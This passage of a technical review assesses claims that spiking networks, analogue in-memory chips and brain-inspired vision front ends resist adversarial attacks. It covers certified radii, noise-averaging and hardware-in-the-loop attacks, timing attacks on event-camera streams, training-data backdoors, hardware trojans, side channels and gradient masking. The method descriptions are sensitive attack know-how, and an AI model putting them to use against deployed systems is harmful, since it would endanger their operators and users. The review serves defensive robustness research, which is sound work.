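The case of a single time step is easy to follow. If an attacker raises a pixel's brightness from 0.50 to 0.52, the random number that decides whether it spikes gives a different result only when it falls between those values, which happens 2% of the time. Across the whole image, the chance that any spike differs is at most the sum of the changes, ‖δ‖₁. No class probability can then move by more than ‖δ‖₁, so the majority answer is safe as long as

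‖δ‖₁ < (p_a − p_b)/2

Even if the network always gives the same answer, the radius can't exceed 0.5. On the usual 0 to 255 scale, a radius of 0.5 lets an attacker change one pixel value by 127 steps, or 127 values by one step each. The standard attack budget of 8/255 allows a total change of about 96 on a CIFAR image, nearly 200 times the maximum radius.

For T time steps, Mukhoty and colleagues prove a much smaller radius:

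R = (p_a − 0.5) / (T·3^(T−1))

At four time steps, the largest possible radius is 0.0046, enough to change one pixel value by one brightness step. They note that a tighter proof might enlarge it, and extending the argument for one time step does so. The chance that any spike differs over T steps is at most T·‖δ‖₁, so the factor 3^(T−1) is unnecessary and the largest radius is 0.5/T. At four steps that is 0.125, or 32 brightness steps on one pixel value, still tiny compared with the standard attack.

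The certificate applies to the majority vote over many runs of the network, not to a single run. Even if 100 runs all agree, the lower bound on p_a at 99.9% confidence is only 0.93. Running the network 100 times also uses much of the energy that spikes were meant to save.

Mukhoty and colleagues also trained rate-coded networks on attacked images and tested them with FGSM and PGD at budgets up to 8/255. They found these networks more robust than SNN-RAT, but the certificate no longer applies at those budgets, so the evidence is again only that the networks withstood particular attacks. The proof does not depend on spiking neurons and would work equally well for a conventional network that received the same random black-and-white images.

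### What the need for training implies

Directly coded spiking networks are not intrinsically robust, because they don't resist informed attackers without being trained to. On CIFAR-100, a WideResNet-16 trained with either TGO or the sparsity penalty had less than 0.5% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD unless it was also trained on attacked images.

Such training also works at least as well without spikes. Özdenizci and Legenstein's most robust conventional VGG-11, trained with a perturbation budget of 8/255, kept 53.4% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 26.9% for the best spiking copy they report. They fine-tuned the copy at only 2/255 because larger budgets made spiking training unstable. Better training might narrow the gap, but the gain would come from the training, and conventional networks can benefit from that too.

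Random input codes remain the exception. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, Özdenizci and Legenstein tested a Poisson-coded network trained without attacked images. It kept 11.9% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 4/255, while an ordinary directly coded network kept 0.05%. The true advantage may be smaller, because the attack averaged over only two draws of the spikes and the Poisson network also used a different form of normalisation. The part of the intrinsic robustness claim that still holds is mostly about randomness, which the physical noise of analogue hardware might also provide.

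## Noise, faults and new weaknesses in neuromorphic hardware

Analogue in-memory chips are inherently noisy, and the noise affects any network that runs on them, spiking or not. IBM researchers ran a network on one such chip and found it harder to fool than in digital form. It is less clear how well the chip would resist an attacker who averaged out the noise.

### How a crossbar multiplies, and where its errors come from

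Engineers call an analogue chip's memory grid a crossbar. With input voltages V on the rows and weights stored as conductances G, column j delivers a current of

I_j = Σᵢ Vᵢ·Gᵢⱼ

With 0.2 and 0.1 volts on two rows and conductances of 50 and 20 microsiemens, the column carries 10 + 2 = 12 microamps. A conductance can't be negative, so most designs use a pair of cells for each weight and subtract one current from the other. Converters at the edges turn digital inputs into voltages and column currents back into digital numbers.

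Programming error arises when the chip's operator sets the conductances. If the first cell ends up at 53 microsiemens instead of 50, the column delivers 12.6 microamps instead of 12, and it does so every time until someone reprograms the cell. Read noise recurs, because a cell's conductance flickers from one moment to the next. Output noise also recurs, but it comes from the amplifiers and other circuits at the end of the column. *ASSERT* (2026) fits a simple model to measurements from several physical chips:

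y = x(W + ε_W) + ε_Y

Here x is the input, W the weights, ε_W the errors in the weights and ε_Y the error at the output. Halving the voltages in the example would halve the effect of the misprogrammed cell, from 0.6 to 0.3 microamps, but would not change the output noise.

Some errors are systematic. The converters round their values, wire resistance lowers the voltage that reaches distant cells, and a few cells may be stuck at one conductance. Conductances also drift after programming.

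### The IBM experiment

In *The inherent adversarial robustness of analog in-memory computing*, Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2025) ran a small residual network (ResNet) on CIFAR-10 using IBM's HERMES chip. The chip holds about 4.2 million weights in phase-change memory. Each memory cell contains a material that conducts well when crystalline, poorly when glassy, and moderately in between. The network was a conventional one without spikes, so the experiment is evidence only about analogue noise.

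Before using the chip, the researchers retrained the network with random noise on its weights, as is usual for analogue hardware. This training can itself make a network harder to fool, so they compared five platforms to separate its effect from the chip's.

| Platform | Clean accuracy | Attacks built on |
|---|---|---|
| Original network in software | 88.42% | the same platform |
| Retrained network in software | 87.80% | the same platform |
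| Simulated digital chip with 4-bit weights | 86.56% | the same platform |
| Software model of the analogue chip | 84.85% | the same platform |
| Analogue chip | 84.31% | the software model of the chip |

The team used PGD and two gradient-free attacks, Square Attack and OnePixel. OnePixel changes only a few pixels. For each attack, they varied the number of iterations and the size of the change, but kept the changes too small to alter what the picture showed. They measured the attack success rate only on images that the platform had classified correctly, so the analogue chip's lower accuracy on clean images did not count against it.

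The analogue chip was the hardest to fool under all three attacks, and its software model gave similar results. Retraining had already helped somewhat, and the digital chip's coarse weights helped a little more, so only part of the improvement over the original network came from analogue noise. The analogue chip's accuracy on unattacked inputs was 4.11 percentage points below the original network's. Lammie and colleagues point out that this robustness requires no extra hardware or changes to the usual training, but accept that dedicated defences may work better. They did not test an adversarially trained network.

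They also simulated the chip running RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, about 30 times as many as the chip can hold. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The simulated chip again resisted the attack better than the digital versions did, but its accuracy on unaltered sentences was 81.96%, compared with 86.20% for the original model. The attack was supposed to preserve each sentence's meaning, but some of the altered sentences printed in the paper are garbled, so the result is weaker evidence about robustness to small changes that a reader would overlook.

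### Which noise helps

To find the source of the robustness, Lammie and colleagues simulated one kind of noise at a time, setting its strength so that each kind reduced accuracy on clean inputs by about 5%. Output noise protected the network more than weight noise did. The real chip has both, and its robustness fell between the two. According to the team, output noise protects more because its size doesn't depend on the input, whereas the effect of weight noise does.

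More noise made the network more robust but less accurate. Weight noise alone matched the chip's robustness only when it was strong enough to lower clean accuracy by about 5%. With drift over a simulated week, the network also tended to become harder to fool, but its clean accuracy fell from 87.06% to 80.87%.

Recurring noise and noise that entered only once, during programming, had the same effect on robustness. This is surprising if randomness is what stops the attacker, because a network with one-time noise gives the same answer every time, and an attacker who knew the programmed weights could compute its exact gradients. Perhaps the team built its attacks on one random set of programming errors and tested them on another, which would make them transfer attacks. Or perhaps the altered weights made the network harder to fool. The paper doesn't specify which sets of errors it used, and only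 robustness that came from the altered weights themselves would survive an attacker who measured the chip.

### Attacks with the chip in the loop

In their main comparison, Lammie and colleagues used a model of the analogue chip to generate the attacks on it, but generated the attacks on every other platform using the platform itself. They therefore also ran "hardware-in-the-loop" attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the chip, using PGD and OnePixel on 1,000 test images.

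PGD needs gradients, but the chip computes only in the forward direction. The team first estimated its actual weights by sending 2,000 random inputs x_b through each crossbar, recording the outputs ỹ_b, and solving

Ĝ = arg min over G of Σ_b ‖G·x_b − ỹ_b‖

They then ran each image through the chip, recorded the inputs to every layer, and used these with the estimated weights to compute gradients in software. They changed the image slightly and repeated the process.

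These attacks fooled the chip more often than attacks built on the model, so the main comparison had overstated the chip's robustness. Even with physical access to the hardware, though, attackers succeeded less often than they did against the digital chip.

However, the paper describes no averaging of gradients over repeated runs, which is the standard remedy for randomness. The attacker averaged out much of the read noise in the weights by estimating them from 2,000 multiplications, but each gradient still relied on layer inputs from a single noisy run. A stronger attacker could build a software copy from the estimated weights, run hundreds of PGD steps on it while averaging over simulated noise, and use the chip only to check the results.

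Such a copy may be able to reproduce much of the chip's error. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) identifies programming noise and converter noise as the dominant errors in analogue in-memory computing. Programming errors stay the same from run to run, apart from drift, and the rounding in the converters is predictable.

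Lammie and colleagues included the two gradient-free attacks because gradient masking doesn't affect them. Noise still can, however. Square Attack uses the network's score to choose which random changes to keep, so one noisy reading can make it discard a useful change or keep a useless one. An attacker could reduce these errors by repeating each query and averaging the scores, though this requires more queries.

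Sorrentino, Covi and colleagues (2026) did average over hardware noise in *Hardware-Aware Model Inversion in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks*, but their attack used a trained network to reconstruct a typical input of some class, which is called model inversion. They simulated a small spiking network on a crossbar of memristors, memory devices whose resistance depends on the voltages they have previously received. At each step, the attack averaged its gradient over several random draws of the hardware noise and the input spikes. For one MNIST digit, the reconstruction scored 0.360 for structural similarity, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.368 when the same attack was run on the network without hardware noise, so the noise barely hindered it. An attack that tries to cause errors could average its gradients in the same way.

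Lammie and colleagues also argue that an attack built on one chip would be of little use against many chips at once, because every chip has its own programming errors. But the attacks they built on the generic chip model fooled the real chip about as often as they fooled the model, so an attacker may not need a separate attack for every chip.

### Robustness that depends on the attacker's ignorance

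An earlier simulation study, *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks* (Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020), measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the hardware. It modelled crossbars whose errors came mainly from the resistance of wires and circuits, and ran a conventional ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. The network's clean accuracy was 88.34% on the least accurate crossbar and 92.44% on digital hardware. The table gives robust accuracy under 30 steps of PGD.

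| Attack | Digital hardware | Crossbar, attacker assumes digital hardware | Crossbar, attacker knows the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, ε = 1/255 | 19.64% | 54.98% | 28.84% |
| White-box, ε = 2/255 | 0.51% | 17.22% | 1.87% |
| Black-box, ε = 4/255 | 18.91% | 30.35% | 1.27% |

The crossbar lost most of its white-box advantage when the attacker knew the hardware. In the black-box test, the attacker trained substitute networks on the target's outputs and used those networks to create the adversarial images. The crossbar did far worse than digital hardware when the attacker queried it instead of a digital version.

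In the first white-box test, rounding the input to 4 bits on digital hardware gave 55.29%, almost the same as the crossbar's 54.98%. The attacker again did not know about the defence. A crossbar's unusual errors may therefore help in much the same way as any other change to the computation that the attacker does not expect.

A wrong guess about the hardware can weaken an attack. Against the most accurate crossbar, an attacker who assumed digital hardware reduced accuracy to 17.56% at 1/255, while one who used a model of the wrong crossbar reduced it only to 43.45%. A manufacturer could benefit from keeping the hardware details secret, but secrecy would not make the hardware intrinsically robust.

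Engineers are also trying to remove the noise. *Achieving high precision in analog in-memory computing systems* (Mannocci, Larelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for this, including error-correcting codes and splitting each weight across several cells. Lammie and colleagues expect the inherent robustness of analogue chips to shrink as such methods improve. They suggest that designers could keep or add some output noise on purpose, but the noise would then be a deliberate defence that reduces accuracy, and a digital chip could adopt it too.

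### Training with broken devices

Some memristors get stuck at one conductance during manufacture or use. In *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks*, Joksas, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a network to cope with stuck devices also helps it resist attacks. They simulated a network with one hidden layer of 32 units and trained it on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. At each training step, they simulated a new random selection of devices, for example 20%, as stuck in the off state.

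On hardware with stuck devices, this network stayed more accurate under FGSM attack than one with ordinary training. The fault rate assumed in training did not have to match the real one. When 10% of the devices were stuck, a network trained for 20% did even better than one trained for 10%. Joksas and colleagues think the training works like noise injection, a known way to make conventional networks less sensitive to small changes.

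The experiment doesn't fully separate robustness to faults from robustness to attacks. The ordinary network was already less accurate on the faulty hardware before any attack, so part of its disadvantage under attack came from the faults. Measuring attack success only on images that each network had classified correctly would have corrected for this. The attack was also weak because it took only one step and used gradients computed as if no device were stuck. An attacker who located the stuck devices might do considerably better.

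*Nonideality-Aware Training for Accurate and Robust Low-Power Memristive Neural Networks* (2021) reports that networks trained with one kind of hardware imperfection usually made fewer errors than ordinary networks, even when tested with a different kind. This result is useful to builders of memristive chips, but the experiment did not include an adversary. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* argues that device studies often report noise or robustness without defining what an attacker knows, can access or wants.

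### Surviving random damage

Spiking systems can tolerate a great deal of random damage if their designers build in enough redundancy. *Intrinsic Numerical Robustness and Fault Tolerance in a Neuromorphic Algorithm* (Theilman and Aimone, 2026) studies a spiking network that solves equations from physics. The network divides a surface into a mesh and finds a value, such as electric field strength, at every mesh point. *Solving Sparse Finite Element Problems on Neuromorphic Hardware* (Theilman and Aimone, 2025) describes how 8 to 16 neurons jointly compute each value. Half of these neurons raise the value with each spike, and the other half lower it. Every neuron adjusts its own firing to reduce the remaining error, so when some stop firing, the others fire more to compensate.

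In simulations with 16 neurons per mesh point, the network could lose up to 32% of its neurons at random before its accuracy fell significantly. Even with half of its neurons gone, the errors were concentrated at the few mesh points that happened to lose too many. The network could also lose up to 90% of its spikes with "no appreciable" loss of accuracy, although the paper uses this phrase for any error within a factor of ten of the original.

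An adversary would choose which neurons to remove. A mesh of 1,000 points with 16 neurons each has 16,000 neurons, so a random loss of 32% removes about 5,100. The chance that a given point loses all eight neurons that push its value up is 0.32⁸, or about 1 in 9,000. An adversary would need to remove only those eight, 0.05% of the total, to stop the point from holding a positive value.

Theilman and Aimone don't expect all neuromorphic algorithms to share this tolerance, and they describe the robustness of spiking AI as an open question. They also expect time-to-first-spike codes to be brittle, but *Hardware-Software Co-Design for Event-Driven SNN Deployment on Low-Cost Neuromorphic FPGAs* (2026) reports that a classifier using such a code degraded gradually. Its accuracy fell from 87.40% to 82.38% when the researchers dropped half of the input spikes at random, and to 69.74% when they dropped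 three quarters. A classification usually draws on many values, so it may survive the loss of a spike that ruins one of them. The hardware was digital and gave identical predictions in five repeated runs, so it had no noise that could hinder an attacker.

### Altered event-camera streams

Event cameras record the timing of each event, which gives attackers a target that ordinary photographs don't have. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Time Is All It Takes*, attacked spiking networks by moving existing events to different times. Their attack adds and deletes no events, so the total at each pixel stays the same. A check that only counts events would not detect the change, and real event cameras already have some timing jitter.

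The attacker can limit how far each event moves, the total movement, or the number of events that move. The attack assigns probabilities to each event's possible new times and adjusts them using gradients. At each step, it converts the probabilities into an actual recording that respects the limit and tests the network on it.

On DVS-Gesture, a set of event-camera recordings of hand and arm movements, the white-box attack succeeded more than 90% of the time while moving fewer than 2% of the events. Yu and colleagues also attacked networks trained to resist changes in timing, and concluded that current defences do not reliably stop the attack. Networks that received the number of events in each time bin resisted the attack better than those that received only whether any had occurred.

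Bu and colleagues had earlier found that shuffling spike times barely affected accuracy, even on event-camera data. That seems to conflict with this result, but they shuffled the spikes at random inside the network, while Yu and colleagues moved carefully chosen events at the input.

### Backdoors, trojans and side channels

An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding altered examples to the training data, so that the network learns to give a wrong answer whenever a hidden trigger appears. In event data, the trigger can be a visible mark or a pattern in time, such as a brief rhythm of events. The network behaves normally on all other inputs, so neither its clean accuracy nor its robust accuracy would necessarily reveal the backdoor.

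A hardware trojan is a malicious change to the chip itself. *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (Raptis, Kling and colleagues, 2025) presents one that fits within a single neuron. The circuit monitors the neuron's output for a sequence of spikes that doesn't occur in normal use. When a specially made input produces that sequence, the neuron starts firing constantly and never recovers. Its extra spikes spread through the network and corrupt later decisions too. The attacker in this scenario is a supplier who both designs the chip and trains the customer's network.

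Raptis and colleagues found a suitable neuron for the trojan by simulating faults one at a time. Many faults caused no new errors, but others did serious damage. The trojan needed only one neuron, even in a test network of 25,099. A test that disabled neurons at random might therefore miss the neuron an attacker would choose and make this network look highly fault-tolerant.

Side-channel attacks use information that leaks from the hardware as it runs, such as its power consumption or timing. An event-driven chip uses more power when more spikes arrive, so its power use can reveal how active the network is. Analogue crossbars also leak information, because their currents depend on the inputs and the stored weights. *ARMOR-IMC* (2026) considers both an attacker who monitors an analogue chip's total power consumption and a supply-chain insider who manipulates manufacturing to cause defects.

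Faults can also make a network leak more information about its training data. In Sorrentino and colleagues' simulations, disturbing the neurons' firing thresholds raised the similarity of the reconstructed images by up to 51.8%. Noise in the weights reduced the similarity, and losing or shifting spikes lowered the network's accuracy without consistently helping the attacker. Two faulty chips with similar accuracy could therefore leak very different amounts of information.

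Some of these weaknesses would be hard to fix once a chip has left the factory. Joksas and colleagues note that reprogramming a memristive array often requires specialised equipment, so a manufacturer that discovers a vulnerability may have to recall the devices.

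## Robustness from copying the visual cortex, feedback and dendrites

Some researchers borrow other features of the brain, mostly for networks without spikes. They have put a model of the visual cortex in a network's first layer, trained networks to match recordings from animals' brains, and imitated dendrites, the branches of nerve cells. Some of these methods do improve robustness, but much less than adversarial training does, and much of the benefit comes from techniques that aren't specific to brains, such as adding noise.

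### A model of the visual cortex as the first layer

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Many of its neurons respond to edges or stripes at a particular angle. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) began by testing whether networks that resemble V1 are harder to fool. They measured how well the internal activity of each of 30 image classifiers predicted the responses of 102 macaque V1 neurons to 450 images. The better predictors also kept more accuracy under weak white-box attacks, with a correlation of 0.85, or 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks. It is unclear which property causes the other, since the adversarially trained networks predicted V1 better than all the others without being trained to resemble it.

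The team then built VOneNet, which replaces the first layers of a conventional network with a fixed model of V1 and trains the remaining layers as usual. The model begins with 512 channels of Gabor filters, which are small patches of stripes that fade out towards the edges. Apart from a constant, each filter has the form

G(x, y) = exp[−½(x′²/σ_x² + y′²/σ_y²)] · cos(2πf·x′ + φ)

Here x′ and y′ are the pixel's coordinates, rotated to the angle of the stripes. The frequency f sets how fine the stripes are, φ shifts them sideways, and σ_x and σ_y set the size of the patch. The team drew the angles, frequencies and sizes from published measurements of monkey neurons.

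Half of the channels imitate "simple cells", which output the filter's response if it is positive and zero otherwise. The other half imitate "complex cells", which combine the responses a and b of two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart:

c = √[(a² + b²)/2]

If an edge gives a = 3 and b = 4, then c is about 3.5. Moving the edge slightly might change the responses to a = 5 and b = 0, but c stays the same. A complex cell therefore detects an edge without depending much on its exact position.

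The last stage adds noise. A V1 neuron responds differently each time an animal sees the same image, and the variance of its spike count is roughly equal to the mean. VOneNet adds Gaussian noise with this property, scaled to the number of spikes a neuron fires in 25 milliseconds. The average response in that time is 0.324 spikes, so the noise on a response of that size has a standard deviation of 0.57 spikes, which is larger than the response. The noise stays on after training.

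The table compares versions of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet. The white-box column shows average accuracy under six PGD attacks, and the last column shows average accuracy on images degraded by noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions.

| Network | Clean | White-box attacks | Degraded images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| Adversarial training at 4/255 | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |
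| Training on noisy and restyled images | 74.1% | 17.3% | 52.6% |
| VOneNet | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |

VOneNet almost matched adversarial training under attack without needing attacked images during training, and it lost 3.9 points of clean accuracy, compared with 13.2 for adversarial training. But the attacks were very weak. The two L∞ budgets were 1/1020 and 1/255, which are a quarter of a brightness step and one whole step in an ordinary image file, so such a file can't store the smaller change. The adversarially trained network had learned to resist changes four times the larger budget.

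At a budget of 1/255, VOneNet kept about 30% accuracy. When the team averaged each gradient over 128 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 26.0% on a sample of 500 images, far above the ordinary network's 0.8%. At 4/255, VOneNet's accuracy was close to chance. The front end gave real protection against these attacks, but only at budgets well below those in most of the experiments on spiking networks.

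### How much of the gain comes from noise

Dapello and colleagues removed or changed one part of the front end at a time and retrained the network. Removing the noise lowered accuracy under the white-box attacks by 30.6 points, which is 88% of VOneNet's advantage over the ordinary network, and raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points. No other change lowered accuracy under attack by more than 4.5 points.

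When the team added the same noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50, the average gain across attacks and degraded images was less than half of VOneNet's. The filters contribute little on their own but make the noise more effective.

To check whether the noise was merely disturbing the attacker's gradients, the team trained a VOneNet with noise, then switched the noise off during both the attack and the final classification. The network kept more than half of its gain in white-box robustness. This is the best evidence that the robustness is partly real, because this version has no randomness for an attack to average over. The later layers apparently learned to rely on features that survive noise.

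The match to biology seems to matter less. When Dapello and colleagues replaced the measured distributions of angles, frequencies and sizes with uniform ones, accuracy under attack changed by only 0.4 points, within the margin of error. The versions with and without noise also predicted V1 responses about equally well, although their robustness differed by 30.6 points. So how closely a network resembles V1 doesn't determine how well it resists attacks, at least by this measure of resemblance.

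Some parts of the front end helped with one problem and hurt with another. Removing the finest stripes lowered accuracy under attack by 3.8 points but raised it on degraded images by 1.9 points. Removing the simple cells lowered accuracy most on degraded images, by 4.8 points.

### The front end at standard attack budgets

Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, retested the V1 front end, followed by a small conventional network, on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. They attacked it with 20-step PGD, averaging the gradient over ten noise draws at each step, and with AutoAttack.

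They compared the front end with a scattering transform, a mathematical tool that is not based on recordings from animals. The transform passes the image through fixed wavelet filters of several sizes and angles, keeps the strength of each response, and averages it over small areas. In the table, σ is the standard deviation of Gaussian noise that has the same strength everywhere.

| First layer | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
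|---|---|---|---|
| V1 filters, V1-like noise | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| V1 filters, no noise | 64.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Random filters, V1-like noise | 68.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% |
| Scattering transform, σ = 0.1 | 56.3% | 20.7% | 39.8% |
| Scattering transform, σ = 0.2 | 46.1% | 24.8% | 39.9% |
| Ordinary first layer, adversarial training | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

With V1 filters and V1-like noise, the network scored slightly below the 10% expected from guessing. It needed both the filters and the noise, which agrees with the ImageNet experiments. But the scattering transform with plain noise scored more than twice as high at similar clean accuracy, so the careful fit to monkey neurons wasn't the best way to get this kind of robustness.

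AutoAttack should be at least as strong as PGD. It was when used on the adversarially trained network, but it was much weaker on the noisy networks, which suggests that the noise was interfering with the attack. If we take each network's lower score from the two attacks, the adversarially trained network still scores highest, at 26.2%. The best scattering network scores 24.8%, and its clean accuracy was 12 points lower. The noisy networks' scores might fall further if the attacks used more than ten noise draws per step.

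The retest may slightly understate how well the V1 model performs. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) adapted VOneNets to small images by narrowing the assumed field of view from 8 degrees to 2, because a small picture covers less of a scene. Su and Kempe report using the default settings, so their filters may have been poorly suited to CIFAR-10.

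That paper's title also conflicts with the finding that uniform distributions work as well as measured ones. The disagreement may depend on the test. The paper measured accuracy on Tiny ImageNet-C, a set of small photographs degraded in 15 ways. In the original experiments, the uniform version lost 1.1 points on degraded images but none under attack.

*Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) extends the idea to processing that happens before the cortex. Its VOneNets for Tiny ImageNet ran without noise, so any gain there has to come from the filters and other fixed processing, which had given little protection against attacks in the earlier experiments.

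### Training on recordings from mice and monkeys

Instead of designing a front end by hand, researchers can train a network to match brain activity directly. The network learns its usual task and a second one at the same time:

total loss = classification loss + α · mismatch with the neural data

The weight α sets how much the second task counts. Researchers hope that the brain ignores the fragile patterns that attackers exploit, and that a network trained to respond more like the brain will learn to ignore them too.

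*Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (2019), by Li and colleagues, used recordings from about 8,000 neurons in mouse V1. For each pair of images, the team calculated how similar the neurons' responses were, then trained a network so that its internal responses had the same pattern of similarities. Single recordings are noisy, so the team calculated the similarities from a model it had trained to predict the neurons' responses.

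*Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (2021), by Safarani, Nix and colleagues, used a more direct method, training one network both to classify images and to predict the responses of 458 macaque V1 neurons. Dapello and others later used the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of visual processing that is important for recognising objects. They trained a network so that its responses to a set of images were arranged like those of 188 macaque IT neurons.

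Mineault and colleagues collected the results. The gains are in percentage points over the same kind of network without neural data.

| Recordings | Test | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse V1 | Random noise, grey CIFAR-10 | 22.5 |
| Mouse V1 | Random noise, grey CIFAR-100 | 12.9 |
| Macaque V1 | Degraded Tiny ImageNet | 9.0 |
| Macaque IT | PGD, ε = 0.001, images like those in the recordings | 20.9 |
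| Macaque IT | PGD, ε = 0.002, everyday photographs | 11.1 |

Only the last two rows involve an attacker, and the attack budgets were about one quarter and one half of a brightness step. Li's team also attacked its networks and found a clear improvement over ordinary training. But on the team's L∞ measure, the network trained on mouse data scored 0.0034, while the best adversarially trained network scored 0.029, more than eight times as much.

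As a control, Li's team also shuffled the neural data, which gave no comparable benefit. The improvement therefore depended on which responses went with which images, and didn't come merely from giving the network an extra task. It could still have come from information in the images' pixels rather than anything specific to the brain, because shuffling removes both. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) found a correlation of 0.83 between the similarities from the mouse model and simple similarities between the images' pixels. The paper proposes using pixel similarities as the training target instead, which requires no animals.

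Brain recordings from people are easier to collect with electrodes on the scalp (EEG), but the electrodes pick up the blurred activity of very many neurons. *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models* (2024) used human EEG as the second training task and reported modest but consistent gains in robustness to adversarial attacks.

### How much neural data a transfer would need

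Neural recordings from animals are limited, so Mineault and colleagues used a robust artificial network in place of the brain. They adversarially trained a small "teacher" network on MNIST-1D, a computer-generated dataset of simple one-dimensional signals. They then trained "student" networks either on the teacher's labels alone or on the labels and the similarities between the teacher's internal responses. As with networks trained on neural recordings, the students' training data included only responses to clean examples.

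With the smallest training set and an attack of ε = 0.16, student networks that learned from labels alone had 45% accuracy. Matching the teacher's internal responses raised this to 62%, which supports the idea that robustness can pass from one network to another without attacked examples. Adversarial training without the teacher's internal responses gave 68%. Combining both methods added at most one percentage point, and Mineault and colleagues estimate that roughly doubling the computation for adversarial training could give the same improvement.

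The simulation gives the neural approach an advantage, because the experimenters could read every unit in the teacher without error. When they added noise to the teacher's responses in a version with CIFAR-10, the benefit shrank and eventually disappeared. Real recordings are noisy and cover a small share of the neurons. The team therefore suggests first building a "digital twin", a network that predicts how neurons respond to any image, and using its cleaner predictions as the target.

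From ten published studies, they estimated how much recording such a twin requires. The share of a neuron's predictable response that the model captures grew roughly as

share = S(a·log t + c)

where t is the recording time, a and c are constants fitted to the data, and S is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Extending the curves to a share of 80% gave about 3 hours for macaque V1, 8 for mouse V1 and 26 for macaque V4, an area between V1 and IT. A single session with modern electrodes lasts about 3 to 4 hours.

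These estimates apply to predicting a neuron's response to ordinary images, which is easier than transferring robustness. They also don't show that two parts of the model improve at very different rates with more data. Each neuron has its own "readout", a set of weights that improves quickly, while all neurons share a "core" that represents the processing in the brain area. The core, which is the part that might carry robustness, improves far more slowly. In data from mouse V1, the constant a was 1.13 for the readout and 0.15 for the core. If the logarithms are natural, moving from 50% to 80% on the S-shaped curve takes about 3.4 times as much data for the readout but roughly 10,000 times as much for the core.

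Pooling data from several animals helps because every recorded neuron contributes to the same core. In one study, a core trained on eight mice let researchers model a new mouse from 16 minutes of recording as well as they otherwise could from 76. But Mineault and colleagues see only limited scope for neural data to make AI more robust directly. They recommend recording how neurons respond to adversarial images, which existing datasets lack, and comparing networks trained on those recordings with adversarially trained ones. They are more hopeful that understanding how the brain forms its representations could inspire new algorithms.

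### Feedback and predictive coding

Signals in most image classifiers travel only from the input towards the output. The cortex also has many connections that run back from later areas to earlier ones. According to the theory of predictive coding, a later area uses these connections to predict the activity of an earlier one. If x is the earlier activity and r is the later area's current guess, the prediction might be U·r, where U is a matrix of weights. The later area then corrects its guess in proportion to the error:

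r ← r + η·Uᵀ(x − U·r)

After enough rounds with a small step η, the prediction settles on the closest match to x that the weights can produce. The loop discards any part of a disturbance that no guess could produce, such as speckles in a system that can represent only smooth shapes. It keeps the rest, so an attacker who knows U can choose a disturbance that the system can represent. The attacker can also backpropagate through the rounds, although a long loop may weaken the gradients, just as having many time steps can in a spiking network.

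Recurrent connections, meaning loops of any kind, are easier to build than full predictive coding. Dapello and colleagues tested CORnet-S, a recurrent network modelled on the visual areas of the primate brain. Their stronger attacks reduced its accuracy almost to chance, as they did for ResNet-50 and the older AlexNet, neither of which has loops. Adding the V1 front end then raised accuracy by 36.4 points for CORnet-S and 37.1 for ResNet-50. Recurrence by itself evidently gave little protection, even against these small perturbations. But CORnet-S doesn't predict its earlier activity, so the result is only indirect evidence about predictive coding.

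### Saturated units and the attack that did nothing

A biological neuron receives its inputs on dendrites, branches that do some processing of their own. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) suggested that dendrites could explain why small changes to an image fool artificial networks but not people. An artificial unit adds up very many inputs, so an attacker's tiny changes can accumulate. A stretch of dendrite adds up only some 10 to 100 inputs before it behaves more like a switch, either well below or well above its threshold.

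They didn't model dendrites but pushed ordinary units into a similar state, called saturation, in which a small change in the input hardly affects the output. To do this, they added a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = classification loss + λ · Σ d(h)

The sum runs over all units, and h is a unit's input. The function d(h) is large where the unit's response is steep and small where it is flat. For a sigmoid unit, whose output σ(h) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, d(h) is the slope, σ(h)·(1 − σ(h)). The slope is 0.25 at h = 0 and about 0.007 at h = 5. The weight λ grew gradually during training.

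The saturated networks looked robust on MNIST. Under the one-step FGSM attack with ε = 0.25, a saturated sigmoid network kept 94.4% accuracy, compared with 81.7% after adversarial training and 0% after ordinary training. A saturated convolutional network kept 98.5%. Stronger, iterative attacks also failed in many cases, including one in which the researchers tried to make the network classify a 3 as a 7 and gave up after 30 million steps.

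Within weeks, Brendel and Bethge (2017) replied in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* that the attack had probably failed for numerical reasons. In the common single-precision format, a computer rounds σ(20) to exactly 1. It therefore calculates a slope of 0 instead of about two billionths, and the attacker gets no gradient.

They trained their own saturated network and found that more than 98% of the gradient values were exactly zero. The others were about sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every value was zero, so FGSM returned the image unchanged and the network classified it as before. On the remaining images, the attack succeeded 62% of the time.

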